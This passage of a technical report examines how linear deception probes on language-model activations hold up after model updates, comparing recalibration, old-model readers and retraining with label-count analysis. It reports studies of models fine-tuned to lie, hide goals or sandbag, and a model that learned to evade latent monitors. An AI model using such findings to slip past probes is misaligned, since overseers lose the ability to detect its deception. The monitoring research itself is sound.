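That is the most direct evidence for using the old model as a reader, but it has limits. The comparison covers missed lies but not false alarms. Training also kept the models' output fairly close to the starting model's, so a larger update could produce a bigger difference. Two probes can also agree because they miss the same lies. In the runs with the strictest oversight, the models told few lies that the original probe detected, so much of the remaining deception got past it.

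A separate test shows how much such a probe can miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues took replies from the original models and separated lies told under instruction from spontaneous ones. They then measured how often a lie scored above the truthful reply to the same prompt, where 50% is chance:

| Model | Probe's training replies | Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Model's own | 90–100% | 61% |
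| Llama-3.1-8B | Supplied by the dataset | 90–100% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Model's own | 90–100% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Supplied by the dataset | 90–100% | 53% |

At the threshold in use, the probe flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one. Some of these may not count as lies, since they mislead by omission or euphemism, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful reply. The probe scored each model on its own activations, so this test did not compare an old reader with a new one. But it shows that an accurate copy of the old monitor can still be poor at detecting lies.

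The old threshold may also fail, because the old model, though unchanged, now processes text written by the new one. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on replies supplied by the dataset and applied it to replies written by the 8-billion-parameter model. At thresholds set for high recall, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies. A new model that writes longer or more cautious answers could cause a similar problem, so the operator should reset the threshold using honest replies from the new model, scored through the old model.

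### What the old model cannot know

Hollinsworth and colleagues studied only deception that a reader could detect from the conversation. In their data, the system prompt contains the information the model is supposed to hide, so the old model can read it too. The old model would not have access to a secret that training put into the new model's weights.

Al Zami and colleagues tested this difference with models fine-tuned to lie. They scored each conversation twice, once with the fine-tuned model's activations and once with the base model's. If both sets of activations separate lies from honest answers equally well, the lies must be detectable from the text, and the test provides little evidence about the fine-tuned model's internal state.

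Their detector was a "knowledge direction" rather than an ordinary deception probe. To build it, they asked a model questions that it could answer and questions that nobody could, and wrote the same denial of knowledge after each one. The direction is the difference between the two average activations. Because some datasets are easy to separate by accident, they also scored 1,000 random directions. The numbers in brackets are the AUROC that only the best 2.5% of those directions exceeded:

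| Fine-tuned behaviour | Fine-tuned model's activations | Base model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama hides that it knows the user's gender | 0.861 (0.824) | 0.629 |
| Mistral hides that it knows the user's gender | 0.440 (0.765) | 0.497 (0.784) |
| Llama lies when a greeting triggers it | 0.943 (0.922) | 0.937 (0.911) |
| Llama lies when a time triggers it | 0.940 (0.870) | 0.937 (0.918) |

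The base model did as well as the fine-tuned one on the two triggered behaviours, because the trigger appears in the conversation. It did much worse on Llama's gender secret. In that case, the base model's direction worked only when applied to the fine-tuned model's activations, giving an AUROC of 0.865, as good as a rebuilt direction.

This is one result on one model, and it is only a few hundredths above what random directions achieved. The same test failed on Mistral. The lies and honest answers also differed in topic. An ordinary probe trained on instructed pairs scored 0.524 on Llama's gender secret, so access to the right activations is not enough to detect a lie if the probe doesn't respond to that kind of lie.

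The underlying limit doesn't depend on these experiments. The old model's score is a function of the text alone, so two identical conversations always get the same score, whatever the new model knew when it replied. When an update turns "I do not know the answer." from an honest reply into a lie, as in the earlier example, the old model still gives it the same score. If the text gives no clue in a share q of all pairs of a lie and an honest answer, then

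AUROC ≤ 1 − q/2.

With q at 40%, even a perfect probe on the old model can't exceed 0.8. The probe also can't detect an intention that the new model never writes down. If the new model writes out its reasoning, the operator can include that text in the old model's input, which gives the old model access to any intention stated there.

New knowledge can also cause false alarms. The new model might accurately describe an event that happened after the old model's training ended. If the probe on the old model's activations responds partly to whether a statement seems true, it could flag that honest answer as a lie.

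An old model that receives only text is also an alternative to other text-only monitors, such as a stronger language model asked to judge the conversation. It lacks an activation probe's main advantage over them, which is access to information that only the new model has. But it is unaffected by changes in how the new model represents deception, including changes caused by training against a probe.

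### Running costs

An ordinary probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. The table compares the extra costs for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096:

| | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, 600 anchors | Old model as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation after the update | None | Run the anchors through the new model | None, if the operator kept the old weights |
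| Extra multiplications per token | About 4,000 | About 79 million | Up to about 8 billion |
| Extra memory | Negligible | About 315 MB | About 16 GB at 16-bit precision |
| Works if width or depth changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can use knowledge held only by the new model | Yes | Yes | No |

The anchored probe's extra arithmetic is about 1% of a forward pass. The serving software must also collect activations from every layer, which may take more engineering work than the calculation itself.

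Using the old model requires a second forward pass over the prompt and the reply. If both models are the same size, this could double the arithmetic, but the operator can stop the pass at the layer the probe uses. For a probe at the middle layer, that halves the arithmetic of the second pass and roughly halves the memory. The added delay is also proportionally smaller than the added arithmetic, because the old model can process all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel, while the new model had to generate them one at a time.

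Memory is likely to be the bigger problem for large models. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB at 16-bit precision and 35 GB at 4-bit. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation did not affect their probe's AUROC at 8 or 70 billion parameters, so an operator could probably store the old model at 4-bit. An operator who doesn't need to block replies in real time could also run the old model later, on only a sample of conversations.

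## Retraining the probe

A retrained probe can use anything in the new model's activations, including information that the old model's activations lacked. But it needs labelled examples from the new model, and it can have faults that the old probe didn't have.

### A full refit, step by step

Once the operator has collected and checked honest and deceptive responses, a full refit works as follows:

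1. Divide the examples into separate sets for fitting, choosing settings, setting the threshold and final testing.
2. Run every example through the new model and save the activations at several layers.
3. Compute each feature's mean and spread on the fitting set, and standardise all the activations with them.
4. Fit a logistic regression for each combination of layer and regularisation strength.
5. Keep the combination with the highest AUROC on the second set.
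6. Set a new threshold using the honest responses in the third set.
7. Measure recall and the false-positive rate once, on the final set.

For their probes on harmful prompts, Shire and Kim choose the weights w and the constant b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))),

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and s(xᵢ) is the probe's score. The first term penalises large weights, and a smaller C gives that penalty more influence. They tried eight values of C from 0.0001 to 1 at every second layer. Each time, they fitted the probe on 3,200 prompts and compared the results on another 800, averaging over five random splits. The best value was 0.001 or 0.003 for every model, which is much stronger regularisation than the software's default of 1.

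With 4,096 features and a constant, a linear classifier can almost always perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples. A perfect score on 3,200 training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything.

The held-out test is informative only if related examples stay in the same set. Duan kept prompts built from the same template together, and Shire and Kim did the same with near-duplicates in their second phase. For a deception probe, the honest and deceptive versions of a fact should stay together, and so should repeated answers to the same question.

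An operator with few labels can probably train the new probe on the same layer as the old one. Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis of training choices on Llama 3.3 70B, where the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71.0% of the variation in probe performance. The layer explained 5.8%, the choice of training facts 4.5% and the choice of tokens 0.3%. On the smaller Gemma model they had compared only three layers, all in the middle or later part, so a very early layer could still be a poor choice.

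### Why a full refit needs many labels

A full refit has to estimate thousands of weights, and each one picks up some sampling error. Suppose that honest and deceptive activations form round clouds whose centres are D = 3 standard deviations apart, as in the worked example. The operator takes the difference between the two sample averages as the probe's direction, which is a simpler method than logistic regression. With p features and n examples of each class, the separation along that direction is about

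D² / √(D² + 2p/n).

The table gives the resulting recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The last two columns restrict the probe to 10 directions chosen in advance:

| Lies, with as many honest examples | All 4,096 features | 10 directions that keep the whole gap | 10 directions that keep 80% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 73% | 50% |
| 500 | 29% | 75% | 53% |
| 3,000 | 62% | 75% | 53% |

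With 50 lies to train on, a restricted probe does far better than a full one, even if the restriction removes a fifth of the signal. With 3,000, the full probe does better than this restricted probe, because more labels can't restore the lost signal.

The column for all features is too pessimistic for real models, whose activations vary mostly along far fewer directions. Duan's probes, trained on only about 600 examples each, had median AUROCs on the original models ranging from 0.85 for personal data to 0.99 for refusals. But the same trade-off applies to any partial refit.

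### Staying close to the old weights

One way to reduce the number of labels is to penalise changes to the old probe instead of large weights. The operator minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + λ‖w − w_old‖².

If λ is very large, the direction stays frozen and only the constant b can change, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. If λ is near zero, the result is a full refit without regularisation. In between, each weight ends up at roughly

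(n w_fit + n₀ w_old) / (n + n₀),

where n is the number of new examples, w_fit is the weight they would give on their own, and n₀ is the number of examples that the old weight counts for. Raising λ raises n₀. If n₀ is 200, then 50 new examples move the weight a fifth of the way to its new value and 3,000 move it 94% of the way. The operator can choose λ by testing several values on held-out labels.

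The old and new weights must apply to features on the same scale. If the operator re-estimates the features' means and spreads, the old weights define a different probe, so they have to be converted first.

This penalty makes sense only if the right direction has not moved far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes fitted at successive stages of Olmo's training to detect whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The direction hardly changed after supervised training, with a cosine similarity between later stages of at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. Between the base model and the later stages, the similarity was 0.72 (44 degrees) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (34 degrees) for the 32-billion one. In the worked example, with round clouds, a 44-degree error would cut recall from 75% to 43%. An operator moving from one post-trained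 version to the next could therefore use a strong penalty, but one moving from a base model to a chat model should probably use a weak one.

A large change in the weights may hardly affect the scores, as in the earlier example of two probes at right angles whose scores had a correlation of 0.98. The operator can avoid penalising such changes by replacing the last term with

λ(w − w_old)ᵀ Σ (w − w_old),

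where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new model's activations. This measures how much the two probes' scores differ, apart from a constant shift, and estimating Σ takes no labels.

No published study seems to have tested either penalty on a deception probe after an update. The nearest comparison is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where refitting a harmfulness probe from its old weights worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. That experiment had 1,500 labelled texts, enough that the old weights could add little.

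### Fitting in a few principal components

Principal components are a natural choice for the restricted directions in the table. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The operator can compute them from unlabelled activations, express each response as its position along k of them, and fit k weights instead of thousands.

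Choosing the components is difficult because the ones with the greatest variance may reflect topic or format instead of deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, presented at ICML 2026, examined this problem on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three held-out deception datasets. A probe restricted to a small set of components from its training data did almost as well on a new dataset as a probe trained on that dataset.

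The researchers looked for such components by showing a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each one and asking whether they suggested a form of deception that would carry over to other datasets. Probes using the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and an ideal one on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training set. The researchers tested the probes across datasets on one model, not across model versions, so the results do not show how many labels the method would save after an update.

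### Choosing among ready-made probes

An operator can also train many probes without verified lies and use the few available labels only to choose among them. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Of these, 23 came from a taxonomy of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and seven harmless controls. The other 34 varied the general wording. Each pair produces a training set labeled by instruction, so repeating the process on a new model takes computing time but no human review.

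They then picked one probe using 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets, or 150 labels. Across ten deception datasets on Gemma 2 9B, this raised mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best taxonomy probe for each dataset would have given a mean of 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the choice relies on the test results. The largest difference was on a set of MASK questions about known facts, where instructions about lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

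Small selection sets make the choice uncertain. For a probe with a true AUROC of 0.75, an estimate from 25 examples of each class has a standard error of about 0.07. Averaging over three such sets reduces it to 0.04, which is still larger than the whole gain from selection, 0.032. Comparing probes on the same responses is more precise than these errors suggest, because a hard example tends to affect all the probes.

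With more labels, the choice of probe was fairly stable. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best of 16 taxonomy probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe ranked first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time. The choice was least stable on the datasets where every probe did badly.

An operator who knows what kind of lie to expect may be able to choose a probe without labels. On artificial datasets that each contained one kind of deception, the probe built for that kind beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases. It was among the three best probes in only eight of the 16, so several kinds of instruction may produce similar detectors.

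### How much ranking a refit restores

Duan retrained stale probes on the updated models and measured the share of the lost AUROC that came back:

(AUROC retrained − AUROC frozen) / (AUROC before the update − AUROC frozen).

The median over 42 cells was 0.981, all from Duan's safety monitors, none of which detects deception. Three safety adapters trained from different random seeds lowered the frozen probes' AUROC by similar amounts, with median changes within 0.024 of each other, so the losses did not depend on one unusual training run.

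In Shire and Kim's experiment, refitting changed AUROC by a median of only +0.0020 across 16 sets of results, each covering many layers of one updated model. Four of the 16 changes were negative. In the eight sets that compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, all the changes were positive, with a median of +0.0059.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Shire and Kim count a median fall of 0.02 or more, with most changes negative, as lost separability, so they appear to compare a new probe on the new model with the original probe on the old one. If so, a change near zero means that harmful and harmless prompts are about as separable in the new model as in the old one. Duan's 98% supports the same conclusion, since the retrained probes nearly returned to their original AUROC.

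Retraining improves more on a frozen probe when the frozen probe has lost more AUROC. Suppose a personal-data probe falls from 0.855 to 0.72, about the drop Duan measured. Recovering 98.1% of that loss would raise AUROC by 0.13. Shire and Kim's harmful-prompt probe for Mistral fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, so recovering the same percentage would add less than 0.006. That probe's main problem was its threshold, which the operator could reset without labelled harmful prompts. Retraining could have helped more at layers that Shire and Kim did not select, where weakly regularised probes lost up to 0.157.

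Even in Duan's experiment, labels may have added little, because realignment without them worked about as well for the personal-data probes. Retraining is still useful when realignment isn't enough, as in *Fighting the Drift*.

The new model's activations also limit how well a retrained probe can perform, and an update can raise or lower that limit. When Laubrock fitted a separate authorship probe to each version, the post-trained version's probe did worse at the last position of the prompt in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts.

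*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports the opposite for probes that read information the model must track in a text. On OLMo-2-7B, their accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised training, then levelled off. During reinforcement learning on code in a related model, the model's recall of the information fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend. A probe's accuracy can therefore stay the same while the model's behaviour gets worse.

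### Training sizes and learning curves

The amount of training data varies by a factor of several hundred across existing probes. Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 facts per training set, each under two instructions, while *Telling FIBS* used 152,980 transcripts. AlignmentResearch's *Diverse Deception Linear Probe* for the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think falls between the two and draws on MASK, DolusChat, Liars' Bench and other sources.

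| Probe | What it detects | Labelled examples used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Deception | About 400 |
| Duan | Four other safety tasks | Up to about 600 |
| Shire and Kim | Harmful prompts | 3,200 |
| AlignmentResearch | Deception | About 8,000 |
| *Telling FIBS* | Statements that the model believes are false | 152,980 |

Of these papers, only *Telling FIBS* reports a learning curve for a deception probe. The researchers, at FAR.AI, used the largest models they studied from three families and trained probes on subsets of the data, starting at about 3,000 transcripts. Each subset contained equal numbers of all 28 kinds of example in the dataset, and the researchers averaged results over ten random subsets of each size. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, in which an agent secretly pursues a second task. AUROC improved without levelling off, up to the full training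 set.

That seems to conflict with the results of Hopkins and colleagues, whose detectors improved mostly over the first 400 or so examples. But those detectors were fine-tuned language models, and the improvement was on familiar kinds of lie. The FIBS curve measures transfer to long agent transcripts that look nothing like most of the training data, where more examples may help the probe discard surface cues. The curve also starts at 3,000 examples, so it doesn't show what an operator with 50 or 500 should expect.

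No published study appears to measure how a deception probe's accuracy on a new model version improves with the number of labeled examples from that version. Duan's refits and Shire and Kim's don't show this, because their probes detect things other than deception and each set of results comes from a single training size.

### Examples that can be reused

The FIBS dataset is large because most of its labels don't depend on which model reads the transcript. The researchers call a false statement contextual if the conversation contains clear evidence against it. For example, they take a MASK conversation and add the question "Did you answer accurately?" with the reply "Yes" or "No". If the first answer was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is honest, and if the first answer was honest, the labels are reversed. A few examples instead rely on facts so well known that any competent model should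 believe them.

After an update, an operator can run these transcripts through the new model and refit the probe without checking the new model's beliefs one by one. Almost all the examples are off-policy, and only 5.5% contain reasoning. It is unclear whether probes trained on them detect lies that depend on what a particular model knows.

The researchers tested eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B that pursue hidden goals and deny having them. They trained a separate probe on each version's activations, which is close to refitting a probe after fine-tuning. On five versions, the probe separated false denials of the model's real goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two versions with a secret belief about the user's gender, but only 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails at maths. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation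 included an example of that model deliberately failing. The researchers suggest that without such a reminder the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial would not be a lie.

Cooney and colleagues had also retrained probes on seven of these models, with much weaker results, so performance also depended on the type of probe and its training data. The FIBS result comes from an "axial" probe, a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers. For a model with a width of 4,096, it has about 7.3 million parameters, while six linear probes together have about 25,000.

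The larger probe is not always necessary. On most of the larger models in SHADE-Arena, all four types of probe in the study had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the averaged linear probes reached 0.89 and the axial probe reached 0.98.

### Probes in practice

The UK AI Security Institute publishes a deception probe for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 that follows the instructed-pairs recipe. The model card, *Apollo-Style Deception Probe for deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3.2* (Cooney, 2025), reports 296 fitted checkpoints. Their file names indicate a search over layers, training settings and types of probe, including small neural networks. The default is a layer-48 probe that did best in the search, with its threshold set at 1% false positives on Alpaca. The card warns that the institute has not found these probes to be reliable and suggests using them mainly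 as baselines for other work.

A search this large needs a good selection set. If all 296 probes had a true AUROC of 0.75 and their errors were independent, the best would appear to reach about 0.95 by luck on 25 examples of each class. The real bias would be smaller because the probes share training data and test examples, but the operator still needs separate examples to measure the selected probe's performance.

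Google uses probes in production to detect misuse rather than deception. According to Shire and Kim, *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) states that its findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues evaluated the probes at a single threshold chosen on validation data. Shire and Kim also cite *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026), which studies privacy probes and recommends retraining after fine-tuning and recalibrating after model updates.

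There seems to be no public account of a developer retraining a deployed deception probe for a new model release. Researchers have fitted the published deception probes separately to each model, which avoids moving a probe between models but doesn't measure how much the old one had deteriorated.

### What a refit can make worse

A new probe can become very good at one kind of lie and worse at others. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of each of their ten datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them, far above the default probe's average. An operator who collects new labels from a single setting could get a near-perfect score too and still have a poor monitor.

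Testing a retrained probe on the dataset it was trained on can be misleading. In the post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes trained and tested on the same sandbagging dataset had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on all five models, including one with only a billion parameters. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging examples backwards on all five. The role-play data consists of free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers, so the author suspects that the probes were detecting style or format. Unlike a random split, holding out a whole kind of lie during the refit would reveal this problem.

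Instructed lies are easy enough to produce that an operator may rely on them for every refit, but they introduce their own shortcuts. Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out information. When it answered truthfully about software problems in the 737 MAX, the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly scored it as honest. The default probe may have been responding to the model's departure from its role.

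Mixing examples from two model versions can give the probe a new shortcut. If the honest examples are stored responses from the old model and the lies are fresh ones from the new model, the probe can separate them by which model wrote them. The FIBS researchers guarded against a similar problem by adding off-policy examples to the settings where models had written their own responses. An operator who reuses old responses should include both honest and deceptive ones from each version.

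Retraining also makes it harder to tell whether the model has changed. Suppose that the old probe flagged 2% of the old model's responses and the new probe flags 5% of the new model's. The new model may lie more often, or the new probe may simply be more sensitive. If the operator changed the training recipe, fitting both recipes to both models can separate the two:

| Share of responses flagged | Old model | New model |
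|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| New recipe | 4.8% | 5.0% |

In this invented example, almost all of the increase comes from the recipe. The comparison needs to use the same prompts for both models, with thresholds set for the same false-positive rate. Contextual lies like those in FIBS are useful because their labels stay valid for both versions, so they can also show whether recall has changed.

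Retraining does not protect against a model that has learned to evade probes. Shire and Kim describe *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), in which a model fine-tuned with a very small adapter learned to change its activations along the direction a monitor was reading. The model could still evade monitors after the researchers refitted them on activations recorded when it was not evading monitors. An operator who suspects evasion would need labelled examples of the evasive behaviour itself, which are much harder to collect than examples of ordinary lies.

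## How the number of labels decides between recalibration and retraining

Recalibration estimates one or two numbers and keeps the old probe's direction, along with any error in it. A refit removes that error but has to estimate thousands of weights from the same few labels. *Updating for a New Setting* (Steyerberg, 2019), a textbook chapter on medical risk models, warns that a refit might replace "reliable but slightly biased estimates by unbiased but very unreliable ones". The number of labels needed to make a refit the better choice depends on how wrong the old direction is and how many directions the new probe has to learn.

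### The break-even point

Suppose an operator has n labelled responses from the new model, half of them lies. Within each class, activations vary around the class mean with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each of d dimensions. The two class means are δ apart, and the old probe points at an angle θ to the line between them.

With the old probe, the separation between the classes shrinks to δ cos θ, as explained earlier.

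For the new probe, the operator takes the difference between the two sample means. Each mean comes from n/2 examples, so its error has a variance of 2/n in every direction, and the error in the difference has a variance of 4/n. Over d directions, the squared length of that error adds up to about 4d/n. Almost all of it is at right angles to the true difference, so it lengthens the estimated vector without adding signal. This gives the separation used earlier for a full refit, with n now counting both classes:

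δ² / √(δ² + 4d/n).

Setting this equal to δ cos θ gives the break-even number of labels:

n = 4d / (δ² tan² θ).

The table uses δ = 3, as in the worked example, and assumes that the operator resets the threshold for 1% false positives:

| Error in the old direction | Recall with the old direction | Break-even, d = 50 | Break-even, d = 500 | Break-even, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 71% | 240 | 2,400 | 19,500 |
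| 35° | 55% | 45 | 450 | 3,700 |
| 60° | 20% | 7 | 75 | 610 |

The first two angles are the ends of the range Tsatsos measured for harmful-request probes. At 35°, a refit needs 3,700 labels if it uses all 4,096 directions, but only 45 if the operator can narrow them to 50 without losing any of the gap.

The angle θ also includes any error the old probe had before the update. In this model, a probe fitted on 3,200 labels with 4,096 features is already about 37° off. Random errors in so many dimensions are nearly always at right angles to the update's rotation, so the cosines multiply, and a 35° rotation brings the total to about 49°. The break-even point then falls to about 1,360 labels. If the update causes no rotation, the new probe matches the old one only when it has as many labels as the old one had.

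### What extra honest examples are worth

An operator will usually have many more honest examples than verified lies. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, derive a bound on the error of a similar classifier for classes of any size. With equal classes and independent noise, their result reduces to the refit formula above. For n₁ honest examples and n₂ lies, the balanced sample with the same information has

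4n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

labels. By this measure, 1,000 honest examples and 50 lies are worth about 190 balanced labels. With only 50 honest examples the figure would be 100, and with an unlimited supply it would be 200. Extra honest examples can therefore double the value of a fixed set of lies, but no more than that.

Extra honest examples can save a lot of reviewing in a large refit, though. Matching 3,700 balanced labels takes about 1,850 lies with an equal number of honest examples, or about 1,020 lies with 10,000 honest examples. With only 1,000 honest examples, it takes nearly 13,000 lies.

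At 190 labels, a refit of all 4,096 directions beats the old probe only if the old direction is more than 72° off. At that angle, both probes have a recall of about 8%, so neither is much use. A refit of 50 directions beats the old probe once the old direction is about 19° off.

Fan and Fan show that when a classifier uses every feature, errors can accumulate until it does no better than guessing, even if the classes are perfectly separable. They recommend keeping only the features whose averages differ most clearly between the classes. This suits gene-expression data, where a few genes may carry the signal, but a language model may represent deception weakly across thousands of features. They also warn that projecting the data onto a few directions tends to fail unless each direction uses few features, because noise accumulates this way too. This is less of a problem if the operator has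 enough unlabelled activations to estimate the directions well.

### Where real probes depart from the model

Real activations are correlated and vary much more in some directions than in others. If 50 directions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 4,046 have a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling error in those 4,046 hardly affects the score, and d is effectively about 50. Regularising the logistic regression also limits the damage from noisy directions. Both effects lower the break-even number of labels, so the figures for d = 4,096 are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

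Refitting also takes more labels when lies from the same prompt are correlated or when some labels are wrong. If ten prompts supply five lies each, and lies from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 lies carry as much information as about 17 independent ones. If a fifth of the supposed lies are really honest, the estimated gap between lies and honest responses shrinks by a fifth, which has the same effect on the refit as losing 36% of all the labels.

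The angle can also overstate the old probe's error, as it did for Tsatsos's probes, which kept 88–98% of the separation. Using that fraction instead of cos θ gives a break-even of about 6,200 to 44,000 labels for d = 4,096. Different kinds of lies may also have different gaps δ, and therefore different break-evens.

### Keeping part of the old probe

An operator can also combine the two directions. In the simple model, the best mixture of the old direction and the difference of sample means has a squared separation of

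(δ⁴ sin² θ + δ² cos² θ · v) / (δ² sin² θ + v), where v = 4d/n.

At the break-even of 3,700 labels, each direction alone has a recall of 55%, and the best mixture has 64%. The next table gives the results for 1,000 honest examples and 50 lies, with the old direction 35° off:

| Probe | Separation | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Old direction, new threshold | 2.46 | 55% |
| Refit on all 4,096 directions | 0.92 | 8% |
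| Best mixture over all 4,096 | 2.48 | 56% |
| Refit on 50 directions that keep the whole gap | 2.84 | 70% |
| Refit on 50 directions that keep 80% of the gap | 2.21 | 45% |

With so few labeled lies, mixing a full-width refit into the old probe adds almost nothing. A refit restricted to 50 directions could help a lot, but it can outperform the old probe only if those directions preserve at least 88% of the gap.

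*Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) analyses the same choice for linear classifiers in general. It compares fixing a random share of the weights at their old values with penalising departures from the old weights, the penalty described earlier for probes. In the main classification example, the old and new directions are about 32° apart and the old task has ten times as many labels as the new one. Fixing weights helped only when new labels were scarce and did harm once there were enough of them. The penalty generally gave lower error than fixing the weights.

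For squared loss without regularisation, they also find the exact point at which keeping old weights fixed stops helping. If the old task has four labels per feature and the new task has two, keeping them fixed helps only when the true directions are less than about 36° apart. With three new labels per feature, the limit is about 18°, and with four or more it never helps. The formula requires more labels than features, so it doesn't cover an operator with 50 lies, but it agrees with the simple model that the old weights should be trusted less as new labels accumulate.

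### Updating medical risk models

Medical statisticians have studied this choice for more than two decades, because a risk model built in one hospital often gives wrong probabilities in another. As with a probe, they can re-estimate only the intercept, the intercept and a common slope, or every coefficient. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found these among the most commonly recommended methods, along with extension, which adds new predictors to the old model.

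Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, tested how sample size affects model updating. They took a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 3,339 patients, and updated it on samples from a second study of 40,830 patients. The samples ranged from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths, and the researchers tested each updated model on other patients. The simpler updates were preferable. The researchers advise making larger revisions only when the sample is relatively large, and then shrinking the new coefficients towards their recalibrated values. A penalty that keeps a probe near its old weights uses the same idea.

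Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, turned the choice into a sequence of statistical tests. Each one asks whether a full refit explains the new data significantly better than a simpler option, allowing for the number of extra coefficients:

1. Compare the refit with the original model. If it is not significantly better, keep the original.
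2. Compare it with a new intercept. If it is not significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Compare it with a new intercept and slope. If it is not significantly better, change only those two. Otherwise, adopt the refit.

They tried the procedure on three models. The AUROC after a refit in the table includes a correction for overfitting:

| What the model predicts | New patients (with the outcome) | Coefficients | Update selected | AUROC, original → refit |
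|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk prostate cancer | 278 (136) | 7 | Intercept | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Death after brain injury | 822 (281) | 8 | Full refit | 0.84 → 0.85 |
| Serious infection in feverish children | 2,019 (223) | 12 | Full refit | 0.76 → 0.77 |

The prostate model underestimated the probability of low-risk cancer by a wide margin, because 49% of the new patients had it, compared with 20% of the original patients. Changing the intercept corrected this. Refitting the model would have made its predictions too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.86 instead of the ideal 1, or 0.76 when the refit used only the first 100 patients. Even where the procedure selected a refit, AUROC rose by only 0.01.

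In simulations with five outcomes per coefficient, always refitting gave a mean squared error in the coefficients of 1.3 to 8.0, compared with 0.04 to 1.0 for the procedure. The original model was correct in all of these simulations, so their design favours cautious updating.

The procedure did less well in a later comparison. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) took a model that predicts death after a lung transplant and updated it every quarter for six years. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and a refit had 15 parameters. AUROC was 0.605 with a new intercept each time, 0.603 with no updates, 0.575 with the sequence of tests and 0.570 with constant refitting. The tests had led to a refit five times on too little data, and later updates built on the results. With two years of data per update,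 the differences in overall error between the strategies were no longer significant.

The study closest to the probe operator's problem is *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, by Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026). They froze a score built from 14 survey questions in 2015, then updated it on four later surveys using between 250 and 4,000 labelled responses. Without updates, the score still ranked students as well as before (AUROC 0.852 to 0.860), but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

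With 250 labels, including only 19 to 27 positive cases, a refit lowered AUROC by about 0.04. Changing only the intercept did better in all 50 repetitions for every survey, even when the refit used stronger regularisation. With 1,000 labels and about 100 positive cases, the refit still did slightly worse. In the one survey where the old score was already well calibrated, updating mostly added noise. But the frozen score had lost no ranking performance in any survey, so a refit had none to restore. This result therefore can't show what happens after an update that has rotated a probe's direction.

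### From a dozen coefficients to thousands

A refitted probe has far less data per coefficient than any of these models. The lung-transplant refit did badly with about four deaths per parameter, and a probe with 50 lies and 4,096 features has only about one lie for every 82 weights. The sequence of tests also doesn't work at that scale, because a full refit could match all 1,050 labels even if its new weights were mostly noise.

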